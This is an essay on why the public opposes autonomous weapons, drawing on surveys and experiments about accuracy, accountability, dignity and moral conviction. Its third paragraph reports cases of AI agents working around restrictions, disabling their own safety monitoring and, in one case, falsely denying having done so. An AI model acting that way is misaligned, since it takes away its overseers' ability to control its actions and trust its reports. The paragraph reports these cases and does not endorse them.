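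People's beliefs about what AI is can lead them to misjudge which safeguards a military decision-support system needs. Someone who dismisses the system as autocomplete might conclude that no officer would rely on it, and so see no need for rules about how officers use it. Someone who thinks the system has intentions might worry that it will rebel and overlook the more ordinary danger that it will give wrong coordinates.

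Whether it is a mistake to think that AI has a mind depends on what the person means by "mind". AI can plan a sequence of steps, but certainty that it can suffer goes beyond the evidence. Lin holds that current language models have substantial abilities in bounded areas but lack unified beliefs, intentions and consciousness, though Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, suggested in 2022 that large neural networks might already be slightly conscious.

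The belief that people could lose control of AI is also distinct from the belief that AI is malevolent. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Later that month OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

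These disclosures came after the September polls, although Quinnipiac University's report mentions earlier warnings about rogue AI agents. The fear of losing control of AI now has real cases behind it. Ortutay and Sanders describe it as a risk that once belonged to science fiction and has become a more pressing concern. The cases don't show that any system wished to harm people, since an agent can get around a restriction simply because it prevents the agent from finishing its task.

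None of these agents was a weapon, but the distinction applies to weapons too. An autonomous weapon that kept attacking after an order to stop could kill many people without malice. A person who believes the weapon hates humanity is wrong about its motives but may still be right to demand an off switch.

### Do films and the phrase "killer robots" create the fear?

One explanation for the public's fears is that Hollywood and campaigners created them. Around the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, Gregory McNeal wrote in Forbes that Human Rights Watch, a leading group in the campaign, based its approach on scare tactics, centred on the "killer robots" label. If he was right, much of the opposition to autonomous weapons would be a reaction to the name, and a less frightening one should reduce it.

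Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, used a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans to test whether wording affects opinions of autonomous weapons, and reported the results on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. One question described the weapons in dry military language to half the sample and as "lethal robots" to the other half. A second question, on the campaign for a ban, used either "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. A majority opposed the weapons, with nearly 40% of the whole sample strongly opposed, and a majority supported the idea of a ban campaign under either name.

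With 500 people in each group and opinion close to evenly split, chance can produce a gap of about six percentage points, so Carpenter's test could have missed an effect of two or three points. It is still evidence against an effect large enough to explain majority opposition. Carpenter also interviewed campaigners while researching *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), and says they mainly wanted the label to attract the media, which it seemed to have done.

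Carpenter and Kevin Young then tested the effect of films as well as the label. Writing in Good Authority, a political science website for general readers, they described their experiment as a response to Ed Finn's argument in the New York Times that stories of killer robots are a dangerous way to think about AI. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen from a list. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they had films in mind, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots".

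Neither the label nor the reminder of films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Only the most devoted science fiction viewers were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if the film questions came first.

The link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons is only a correlation, whereas the effect of the reminder was tested in an experiment. But devoted viewers were a small part of the sample, so the results for them are less precise.

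When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons. The researchers concluded that Americans' opposition comes more from legitimate fears about the weapons than from scaremongering.

Another possible explanation for the lack of a general effect is that the group that read about "autonomous weapons" pictured the same thing as the group that read about "killer robots", since most American adults know the Terminator. An experiment that adds one more reminder can show that campaigners add little to a fear people already have, but it can't show how much of that fear came from forty years of films.

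Interviews suggest that some people draw on films when they imagine a bad future with AI. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology, in 2021–22 and, with new participants, in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen. For the bad future, many thought of *The Terminator* first. About a third of the sample used a film as shorthand, assuming the interviewer would know what they meant, though only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

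The good futures were vaguer. Students spoke of better healthcare or safer work but struggled to describe a society in any detail. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap", in which fiction provides many detailed disasters and few detailed successes. The students usually didn't expect the films to come true, but they thought milder versions of the same problems might. This could help explain why experiments find so little effect on opinion, since a film can give people an image of disaster without persuading them that it is likely. The students were young, educated and living in a capital city, so older people or heavy viewers might take the films more literally.

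In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) asked about stories of weaponised AI. YouGov surveyed about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. The researchers described four kinds of story. In one, AI gives an army smarter weapons, and in another, AI overthrows its creators. The other two are about what it means to be human and about machines as companions or guardians.

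The story of smarter weapons was the best known in all four countries, and most respondents said it had influenced their thinking. The story of an uprising came second everywhere except Japan, where 34% said that none of the stories had influenced them. In open-ended answers, people in several countries, especially the United States, worried about malfunctions and about humans using AI for bad purposes. Bode and colleagues conclude that the Terminator may matter less than many assume. Nearly four years later, Quinnipiac similarly found that more Americans feared the people using AI than AI agents.

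The survey also asked whether popular culture had influenced people's views on regulating such weapons. In India 57% said yes, as did 51% in the United States and 39% in France, while 51% of Japanese respondents were unsure. The American figure seems to contradict Young and Carpenter, who found no general effect. But people are poor judges of what has shaped their opinions, and the survey's researchers acknowledge that their questions required a lot of introspection. When they asked people to explain how popular culture had influenced them, 42% of Americans and 76% of Japanese said they didn't know. Many others argued for regulation without mentioning any film or book.

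India is the hardest case for the theory that frightening stories about AI make people oppose its military use. Indian and American respondents were the most familiar with the four kinds of story. More than a quarter of Indians named particular works, mostly Indian films about robots such as *Enthiran*, and only 9% said that none of the stories had influenced them. Yet India was the only country in the 2018 and 2020 Ipsos polls where at least half of respondents supported autonomous weapons, with 50% in 2018 and 56% in 2020. In the 2020 poll, 55% of Americans were opposed, though they were similarly familiar with the stories. Bode and colleagues found that Indians were more likely than the other groups to see advantages in military AI, such as protecting soldiers or reducing deaths.

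## First view: people oppose autonomous weapons because they expect more mistakes

The simplest explanation of opposition to autonomous weapons is that people expect a machine to kill the wrong people more often than a soldier would. India's unusual support for these weapons, alongside the hope that military AI will save lives, fits this explanation. For it to hold, people must care about civilian deaths when they judge weapons, expect more of those deaths from machines, and change their minds when they learn otherwise. There is good evidence that they care. Allison and colleagues had Americans compare military strikes that varied at random in expected civilian casualties, chance of success and type of weapon. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use*, respondents preferred strikes with fewer civilian casualties even when those strikes were less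 likely to succeed. But the type of weapon also mattered when casualties and effectiveness were the same, so expected results may not fully explain people's judgments.

### A choice between two drones

The best test of the other two conditions is an online experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka 2023). On 7–9 June 2022, 999 American adults read a story about a United Nations-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force had intelligence about a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander had to choose between two drones. A human pilot controlled the first remotely and decided which target to hit, while a computer program controlled the second and, once activated, chose targets without further human input.

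Neither drone carries a crew, and all participants read that a strike from afar would keep the troops out of danger. The autonomous drone therefore offered soldiers no extra safety, even though their safety is one of the usual arguments for such weapons. Participants also read that the strike might kill civilians whom the drone or its pilot had mistaken for insurgents.

The researchers then randomly divided the participants into five groups. The control group read nothing more. The second group read that, in previous operations, the two drones had carried an equal risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. The third read the same and also learned that officers in the chain of command had a duty to minimise the risk and would answer for any unlawful killing. The last two groups read that the remote-controlled drone was riskier, by a modest margin in one group and a large margin in the other.

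The stated risks were low, because a strike with a high chance of killing civilians might have seemed indiscriminate whichever drone carried it out. The researchers were guided partly by Bureau of Investigative Journalism data, which suggest that civilians made up about one in eight deaths in American drone strikes.

Participants then said which drone the commander should use and explained their choice in their own words. If they answered "neither", the researchers made them pick one of the two.

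### How much accuracy changed the choice

Only 7% of the control group chose the autonomous drone. An earlier survey found a similar but weaker preference. In that 2015 study by the Open Roboethics Institute, cited by Biały and colleagues, 71% of respondents wanted their own country to use remotely operated weapons rather than autonomous ones, and 60% would rather be attacked by remotely operated weapons.

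Rosendorf and colleagues report odds ratios for the other groups: 2.011 for equal risk compared with no information, 10.24 for a modest advantage compared with equal risk, and 1.241 for a large advantage compared with a modest one. We need the control group's starting level to convert these ratios into percentages. At 7%, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone are 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075.

- With equal risk, the odds are 0.075 × 2.011 ≈ 0.151, which corresponds to 0.151/1.151, or about 13%.
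- With a modest advantage, they are 0.151 × 10.24 ≈ 1.55, or about 61%.
- With a large advantage, they are 1.55 × 1.241 ≈ 1.92, or about 66%.

These percentages could be off by a point or two because the 7% is rounded. The group sizes allow a more exact calculation, and the table shows the only set of whole-number counts that fits those sizes, the 7% and all of the published ratios.

| What participants read about the risk | Chose the autonomous drone | Share |
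|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 of 216 | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 28 of 202 | 14% |
| Equal, and officers are accountable | 31 of 189 | 16% |
| Modestly lower for the autonomous drone | 117 of 188 | 62% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | 137 of 204 | 67% |

An odds ratio of 10.24 means that about four and a half times as many people chose the autonomous drone, a rise of 48 percentage points, when a few words described it as safer. A large safety advantage added only five more points, a difference that chance alone could easily produce, so the size of the advantage had little effect on participants' choices.

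These figures don't mean that 62% of Americans would support autonomous weapons if they were slightly more accurate, because the commander in the story was going to launch a strike and people who wanted no strike still had to pick a drone. Someone can choose an autonomous drone as the safer of two options and still want a treaty banning it. The sample was better educated than the country (63% held a degree, compared with 48% of the population), and Prolific, which supplied the participants, tends to attract younger and more liberal people. The researchers set quotas for gender and party to reduce the imbalance, and the large effect of an accuracy advantage held up in their further checks.

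### What people guess when nobody gives them a number

The experiment shows that information about accuracy changes people's choices. To find out what people believed without that information, the researchers gave the control group's story to a separate sample of 300 Americans and asked them to estimate each drone's risk of hitting the wrong target. The average estimate was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one.

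This is the clearest evidence that a folk belief contributes to opposition. The story didn't describe the program's sensors, training or record, so respondents had to rely on their own idea of how such a program behaves. On average, they expected it to hit the wrong target more often than not. Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, describes two common intuitions about autonomous machines, one that they are reliable and precise, and the other that they run amok and make disastrous mistakes. The respondents' guesses suggest that the second is more common when the machine is a weapon.

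People who guessed that the autonomous drone was the less risky one were also more likely to prefer it, with an odds ratio of 1.036. If that ratio applies to each percentage point of difference, as its size suggests, closing the average gap of 18 points would multiply the odds of preferring the autonomous drone by 1.036¹⁸, or about 1.9. In the main experiment, telling people that the risks were equal multiplied the odds by 2.0. This is roughly what we would expect if the message worked by correcting people's guesses, although the close match is partly luck, since both numbers are uncertain and come from different people.

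This link may not show that expecting more mistakes leads people to oppose autonomous weapons. Respondents gave their estimates just before stating a preference, so some may have chosen the drone that fitted their numbers. Others may have given a high estimate of errors because they dislike the idea of a machine that kills. The main experiment avoids both problems because the researchers supplied the numbers. But its result for equal risk was no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted the sample to match the population, or when they excluded people who couldn't recall the risk they had read about.

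Participants' explanations support the view that expected mistakes matter. Most people in the control group who chose the remote-controlled drone mentioned errors or the difficulty of telling civilians from fighters. One wrote, "I don't believe AI is advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet." The word "yet" suggests that this person could accept a better machine. Another thought a piloted drone was less likely to "perform unexpected actions", a worry more about strange behaviour than average accuracy.

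### Why most people still chose the human pilot at equal risk

If people preferred the human pilot only because they expected the machine to make more mistakes, those who read that the risks were equal should have split about evenly between the two drones. Instead, 86% picked the remote-controlled one. Telling people the risks were equal changed the choice of only six or seven in every hundred.

The forced choice may make this remaining aversion look stronger than it is. Someone who cares most about civilian deaths but slightly prefers human control would choose the human-controlled drone when the risks are equal and the autonomous one when it is slightly safer. Roughly half of the participants seem to have been like this, judging by the 48-point jump between the two groups.

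The participants who still chose the human pilot despite worse odds for civilians are harder to explain. They made up 38% of the group in which the autonomous drone had a modest advantage and 33% of the group in which it had a large one. They clearly showed algorithm aversion, but the 93% who chose the human pilot in the control group may not have, since many of them thought the autonomous drone was worse.

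Some of the remaining aversion may still be about mistakes. Participants may not have believed the figures, or may have believed them for past operations but doubted they would hold in future ones. The figures covered only one kind of error, and a drone with a good average record could still fail in a way that no pilot would. People also tolerate human errors more readily than machine errors, according to psychological research that Rosendorf and colleagues cite, so participants may still object to the machine when both make the same number of mistakes. This last reason comes close to principled opposition because it concerns who may make a mistake rather than what results people expect.

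A third survey, of 1,037 Americans, compared expected mistakes with other possible reasons. Participants rated whether an autonomous drone was better than, worse than or the same as a piloted one in eight respects, including cost, restraint in the use of force and accountability. People were more likely to choose the autonomous drone if they thought that it would misidentify fewer targets, that it was more likely to accomplish the mission, or that killing by a computer program was more ethical than killing by a pilot. Expected mistakes were therefore one influence among several. The other five ratings did not predict people's choices, but this analysis used only about 160 people, too few to rule them out.

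### Accountability and dignity

Campaigners and lawyers often argue that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. If a program kills a family by mistake, it may be unfair to punish a commander who couldn't foresee the error, and it makes no sense to punish the program. Stop Killer Robots reports that in the 2020 Ipsos poll, 53% of people who opposed autonomous weapons said the weapons would be unaccountable, while 42% were concerned about technical failures.

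Yet promising accountability barely changed which drone people chose. Of those who read that officers would answer for unlawful deaths, 16% chose the autonomous drone, compared with 14% of those who read only that the risks were equal. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers found no effect in their larger third survey either. Only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice.

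This null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the message doesn't seem to have changed the belief it targeted. In the third survey, 57% thought it harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths from the autonomous drone, and 55% thought it harder to assign moral responsibility. Participants who had read about accountable officers were no less likely to think so. The promise also applied whichever drone carried out the strike, so it gave participants no reason to think the difference in accountability between the drones had disappeared. An experiment that convinced people that someone would stand trial might find an effect.

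People who saw a larger accountability gap were no more likely to reject the autonomous drone, which is the better evidence against accountability as a main reason for opposing autonomous weapons. Most people agree that the gap exists when a survey raises it, but it doesn't seem to determine which weapon they choose.

The argument from human dignity is about how a person dies, so greater accuracy would not answer it. A machine does not understand what a life is worth, so it treats the person it selects to kill as an entry in a calculation. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, quotes the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warning that remote platforms reduce their targets "to data points".

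To measure concern for dignity, Rosendorf and colleagues recontacted the original participants a month later, and 836 replied. Participants rated their agreement with two statements, that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They also read about a government planning to introduce an autonomous execution module in its prisons, and rated whether it would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. Each person's score was the average of the three answers, on a scale from 1 to 6.

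People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But the link was no longer significant when the researchers weighted the sample, or in either group where the autonomous drone was the safer one. The researchers conclude that people will set aside their concern for dignity for even a modest gain in accuracy. That may be true of many, but this analysis included only about 170 people per group, so it could easily have missed a weak link.

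The score also averages statements that measure different things. The statement about terrorists measures attitudes to enemies, which a person can hold without any opinion on machines. The statement that only humans should kill humans is close to a definition of principled opposition, and averaging it with the other could hide a strong effect.

In the third survey, 71% saw no difference in human dignity between the drones, although 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. None of the written explanations used the word "dignity". Some participants objected on principle. One wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", and another wrote, "Humans have compassion, computers don't." Ordinary people may therefore have a moral objection that the philosophers' term doesn't capture.

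The two kinds of reason can also be hard to separate. One participant said the autonomous drone was more likely to kill innocent civilians because a human "can make the moral choice not to fire". This answer combines a prediction about mistakes with a claim about moral judgment, so a researcher would have to decide whether to classify it as outcome-based or principled opposition.

### The same test in four countries

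The 2022 experiment surveyed only Americans and described only one enemy, an insurgent group that many participants would consider terrorists. Americans might accept any weapon against such an enemy, which would make support look more flexible than it is. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems with an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

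Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* found that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and that the identity of the enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than the others. The center's summary doesn't give the size of these effects, so it's unclear whether a modest advantage in accuracy would produce a majority for the autonomous weapon in, say, Germany. But the results make it unlikely that only Americans are sensitive to accuracy, or that people are sensitive to it only in strikes on terrorists. The researchers registered their design in advance, which limits the scope for picking out favourable results afterwards.

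Two publics can respond to the same information in the same way and still differ in their level of support, as the higher support in China shows. Expected mistakes may explain changes in support within a country better than differences in baseline support between countries.

### What invented error rates leave out

All the risks in these scenarios were hypothetical, and participants received them as settled facts, with no commander, campaigner or journalist disputing them. In a real debate, a defence ministry and a human rights group would publish different figures, and people would have to decide whom to believe. The experiments measure how people would respond to trustworthy information about accuracy, and they may respond quite differently to a government's claim. Other ways of changing beliefs about AI have the same difficulty, and a later section compares them.

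The 2022 design also had no group in which the autonomous drone was the riskier choice. Charli Carpenter had already pointed out the same problem in a 2016 experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz on how the military usefulness of autonomous weapons affects support. In Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), Carpenter wrote that Horowitz's conditions all came from arguments in favour of the weapons, and that a fair test would include civilian deaths, robots going haywire and a greater likelihood of war. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that opposition would probably rise if the weapons performed worse, and agreed that researchers should test this.

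In the choice between two drones, only 7% picked the autonomous one at the start, so bad news about its accuracy could have lowered that share by seven points at most. Researchers would need a different question, such as how strongly people favour a ban, to find out whether bad news reduces support as much as good news increases it. The 48-point jump shows how far opinion can move towards autonomous weapons, but not how far a publicised massacre could move it back.

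Another limitation is that participants judged a single strike, whereas governments decide how armies will fight for years. None of the experiments asked about the number of strikes, which may rise when an army no longer needs a pilot for each one. Suppose remote-controlled drones hit the wrong target in 12 of every 100 strikes and autonomous drones in only 8. If an army launches twice as many strikes after replacing its pilots with programs, it will hit the wrong target 16 times where it used to do so 12 times. People who choose the more accurate drone to protect civilians might oppose that policy if somebody explained it to them.

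### Is the public's guess wrong?

There appears to be no public record that compares the mistakes of autonomous weapons and human operators in combat. Calling the guess of 55% against 37% a misconception, or treating its correction as a solution, would require evidence that autonomous weapons make no more mistakes than human operators.

Even the error rate of human-operated drones is uncertain. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figure of one civilian in every eight deaths doesn't measure misidentification, since a missile can kill a bystander after the pilot has identified the target correctly. The figure therefore can't show that the guess of 37% was too high.

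Human operators make the kind of mistake that respondents feared from the machine. *Above the law*, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross (2023), describes an Israeli strike in Gaza on 16 July 2014. Drone operators mistook several young children for Hamas operatives, and the strike killed four of them and injured four others. A military investigation attributed the error to a misreading of the drone's images.

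The error rate also depends on the rules that operators follow. The Obama administration introduced a standard of "near certainty" for its drone strikes in Pakistan, and *Double Standards* (2021) reports that the change dramatically reduced civilian casualties, although humans piloted the drones both before and after it. If a change of rules can make that much difference, there is no single human error rate to compare with a machine's. An autonomous weapon's error rate would also depend on its settings, such as how confident the program must be before it fires, and a commander could set these cautiously or recklessly.

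The evidence about machines is mostly about their failures. The Patriot, a highly automated American air defence system, has mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. In 2023 Rosendorf and colleagues wrote that no existing technology could distinguish lawful from unlawful targets as well as a human. Image recognition has improved since then, but a picture doesn't settle whether a man in a village is a fighter, a farmer or a fighter who has surrendered. That depends on his conduct, and fighters often hide their status.

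Whether autonomous weapons make more mistakes than humans probably depends on the target. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, searches for enemy radar signals and dives onto the source without further human input. A radar signal is much easier to recognise than an insurgent, so people who expect all autonomous weapons to make more mistakes than humans may be wrong about the Harpy but right about the village in Nigeria, the only case the experiment asked about.

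Participants made their choices in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release gave many people their first direct experience of a capable AI system. Daily use of such systems may since have raised or lowered their estimates of machine error, depending on how often they got wrong answers.

Rosendorf and colleagues expect the public to support autonomous weapons if they prove more reliable than human-operated ones, and warn that limits on them may then become hard to sustain. They advise campaigners for a ban to argue that automated killing is immoral as well as error-prone, because the argument about errors could weaken as the technology improves. Their forecast assumes that the public would learn of the improvement and believe it. For that to happen, armies would have to let outsiders check their targeting records, including those of strikes that killed the wrong people, which armies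 rarely want to do.

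## Second view: opposition rests on moral conviction

Published targeting records would address the concerns of people who object to autonomous weapons because they expect mistakes. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, distinguished that objection from a deeper one. He asked whether the weapons could aim properly and, if they could, "should machines hold the power of life and death over humans?" Human Rights Watch quotes both questions in *Heed the Call* (2018), a report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. People who answer no to the second question oppose the weapons on principle. The International Committee of the Red Cross sorts the arguments in much the same way, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018). It separates objections based on the limits of technology, which may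 lapse as the technology improves, from those that do not depend on what the technology can do.

Many opponents choose a moral objection when a pollster offers it. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, 66% of those who opposed autonomous weapons said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Fewer opponents cited a lack of accountability or technical failures. Since 61% of the whole sample were opposed, about four in ten respondents both opposed the weapons and gave the moral reason. People could give several reasons, so many who gave the moral one may also have worried about errors.

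In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) explains why greater accuracy might not satisfy people who object on principle. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters cannot defend himself by pointing out that other soldiers typically kill three. Sparrow therefore argues that the standard for protecting civilians from deliberate or negligent attack is arguably perfection, however rarely soldiers reach it. A machine that beats the human average would satisfy only someone who cares about nothing but the number of dead civilians. Accuracy is also irrelevant when the target is lawful, because a principled opponent still objects to a program killing an enemy soldier it has correctly identified.

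### Why campaigners cite public opinion

Campaigners for a ban have a legal reason to care what the public thinks. The Martens Clause is a provision in the laws of war for cases that no treaty covers. Its 1977 version protects civilians and combatants in such cases through custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience".

The clause began as a compromise at the Hague peace conference of 1899. The great powers wanted a treaty on the rights and duties of occupying armies, but smaller states thought the proposed rules protected civilians too little. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, broke the deadlock with wording that let people resisting an occupation claim some protection in cases the treaty did not cover. A minority of scholars think he was mainly serving Russia's interests as an expanding empire. Most treaties banning weapons since 1925 have included some form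 of the clause.

Lawyers disagree about the force of the Martens Clause. On the narrowest reading, it only restates that an act is not lawful just because no treaty forbids it. Britain took this position before the International Court of Justice in the 1990s, arguing that the clause did not by itself make nuclear weapons illegal. On the broadest reading, a weapon that offends the public conscience is unlawful for that reason alone. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, arguing that judges should use humanity and public conscience to settle doubts about what existing rules mean. Human Rights Watch argues that even under the weaker readings, states must consider moral objections to a new weapon. One precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted as a precaution after experts had invoked the clause.

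Opinion polls are therefore potential legal evidence, and campaigners have used them that way since Human Rights Watch cited the clause in its 2012 report on autonomous weapons, *Losing Humanity*. Charli Carpenter ran the 2013 YouGov survey to test the claim, and recalled in Duck of Minerva that most of the military personnel in the sample also opposed the weapons. Respondents who were unsure leaned towards caution.

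Human Rights Watch does not think polls are enough, because wording affects the answers and people may answer quickly without moral thought. It gives more weight to experts who have studied the question, and it also counts the positions of governments. This evidence is better informed but less representative of the public, since the experts who sign open letters may not think as most citizens do. Campaigners who treat majority opinion as public conscience also take a risk, because the majority may favour a weapon. In Gallup's survey, more Americans supported than opposed developing autonomous weapons once they were asked to suppose that other nations had them first.

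Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that UN talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate the treaty campaigners want, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. The 128 participating countries will keep talking until 2028.

### Is public revulsion itself a reason?

Sparrow's moral argument for a ban also relies on public opinion. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that, even in war, whoever attacks a person must treat them as a person. An autonomous weapon seems to break this rule, because nobody decides that a particular person should die. But Sparrow objects that if the weapon is only a tool, the officer who launches it does the killing, and existing weapons also kill people nobody has singled out, since officers launch cruise missiles at people they cannot identify and landmines kill whoever steps on them.

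Sparrow therefore bases his argument on what people in a society take to be respectful. Societies differ over how to treat a corpse, but mutilating one in a way that everyone around regards as degrading is a real wrong, even though the dead person suffers nothing. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin. If so, sending it expresses disrespect, and the strength of the feeling is enough to justify seeking a treaty. Waiting to see how the weapons perform would not settle the matter, because using them at all is disrespectful. Sparrow admits that an argument based on convention is much weaker than critics of the weapons might prefer.

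In their reply to Sparrow, also called *Robots and Respect*, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves (2016) deny that autonomous weapons differ morally from the weapons that armies already accept. They add that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, using them might be the more respectful choice. Sparrow could answer that respect for the civilians who survive does not remove the disrespect to the soldier whom the machine kills, but he would then have to explain why that disrespect should outweigh respect for the civilians.

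Another objection is that public revulsion gives governments some reason not to use autonomous weapons, but that saving enough civilian lives would override it. Respecting a custom is one way of respecting the people who hold it, but saving their lives is usually more important. If people in a village feel insulted when a stranger enters a house uninvited, visitors have a good reason to knock, but a firefighter should still break down the door to rescue someone. The example of corpses is harder to reconcile with this objection. Many people would refuse to mutilate the enemy's dead even if the horror of it would end a war sooner, so some conventions of respect seem to hold even when breaking them would do considerable good.

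Revulsion can also stop a project before anyone finds out whether it would save lives. In 2003 the Pentagon planned a market in which traders would bet on political events in the Middle East, hoping that the prices would help predict attacks. American senators called the plan "grotesque" and "disgusting", and the Pentagon dropped it almost at once. Weijers (2020), in *“Just wrong,” “disgusting,” “grotesque”*, treats the case as a problem of the public rejecting potentially life-saving technology. The case shows that disgust has political force, but it does not settle whether the disgust was justified.

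Sparrow's argument also depends on the factual premise that opposition to autonomous weapons expresses a feeling about respect. His evidence was a survey showing high levels of hostility, but people can be hostile for many reasons. Horowitz has pointed out that someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, whatever they think of autonomy. To test the premise, researchers need to measure why people oppose these weapons, as well as whether they do.

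### Four kinds of reasoning

In *Morally opposed?*, Michael Horowitz and Sarah Maxey (2026) argue that two things together determine how stable a person's attitude toward a weapon is. The first is moral conviction, the sense that an issue is a matter of right and wrong rather than of preference or usefulness. The second is whether the person cares about the weapon's inherent characteristics or its results. Combining the two gives four types. Their names come from a draft of the same paper (Horowitz and Maxey 2020), which combined morality with effectiveness instead, but they seem to fit the later version as follows.

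| | Cares about what the weapon is | Cares about what the weapon does |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong moral conviction** | Moral instinct: a machine must not kill, however well it performs | Moral outcome: it is wrong to use a weapon that kills more civilians |
| **Weak moral conviction** | Technology sceptic: distrusts the machine as such, without a strong moral view | Operational outcome: the question is whether it works |

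Only opposition based on moral instinct is principled in the strict sense. Someone in the "moral outcome" group may speak just as passionately and call the weapons evil, yet believe it would be right to use a weapon that spared more civilians, or even wrong to withhold it.

Horowitz and Maxey tested the theory in two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. They found that moral conviction was common but that opponents reasoned in different ways. Some attitudes depended on results, above all on whether the weapons protected civilians. This is good evidence that morality matters to many people, but it undermines campaigners' usual inference that opposition is fixed, because part of the conviction is about civilian deaths, which better weapons might reduce.

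### Judging a weapon by its type

If people can object to a weapon itself, they should sometimes reject it even when it does no more harm than another, and an experiment by Allison, Herzog and Sukin shows that they do. In January 2023, 1,046 American adults read about a conflict in which China and Russia challenged Japan over resources in the East China Sea. The United States was considering striking a factory that made weapons for enemy warships. Each participant compared ten pairs of strikes, which varied at random in target country, weapon, chance of success (65% or 95%) and deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount").

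Allison and colleagues asked participants to rate each strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval). The table gives average ratings, calculated from their published regression, for a strike on a Russian factory with a 65% chance of success.

| Weapon | "Some" deaths | "Many" deaths | "A massive amount" of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Conventional | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
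| Cluster munitions | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Chemical | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Biological | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Nuclear | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Participants rated a nuclear strike that killed "some" people lower than a conventional strike that killed "a massive amount". Given a choice between a nuclear strike with a 95% chance of success and a non-nuclear one with a 65% chance, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time. Fear of retaliation does not explain how they ranked the weapons, because they rated cluster munitions well above chemical weapons even though they thought cluster munitions were the most likely to provoke a counterattack.

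Information about deaths also had less effect on ratings of the least popular weapons. Changing the expected deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered the rating of a conventional strike by 0.7 points, but lowered the rating of a nuclear strike by only 0.3. This fits the view that people had already rejected nuclear weapons on other grounds, but there are two other possible explanations. Ratings near 1 have little room to fall. Also, people who read that a nuclear bomb will kill "some" people may not believe it, or may think of the radiation afterwards, which is a belief about results.

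Allison and colleagues did not include autonomous weapons among the six types they studied, and leave them to future research. Their study shows that Americans can object to a weapon because of its type, but not that they object to autonomous weapons for this reason. Chemical and nuclear weapons acquired their bad reputation over decades, through use and long campaigns. The ratings of cluster munitions suggest that a treaty is not enough to create such a reputation. More than a hundred countries have banned them, but the United States has not, and fewer than a third of the participants strongly supported a ban.

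### A hundred uses of AI

The objection to machines deciding who dies may be part of a wider pattern in how people judge AI. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports an American survey that asked 589 people about 100 uses of AI, from drafting emails to sentencing criminals. Each person judged twelve uses, so about 70 people judged each one. They marked whether each use was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

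Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons had the lowest average rating, 1.31. The researchers then predicted each use's average rating from the share of people who had ticked each quality, using an equation fitted to the other 99 uses. The five qualities explained 91.4% of the variation between uses. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%, so expected harm and benefit account for most of the variation, but a substantial part depends on something else.

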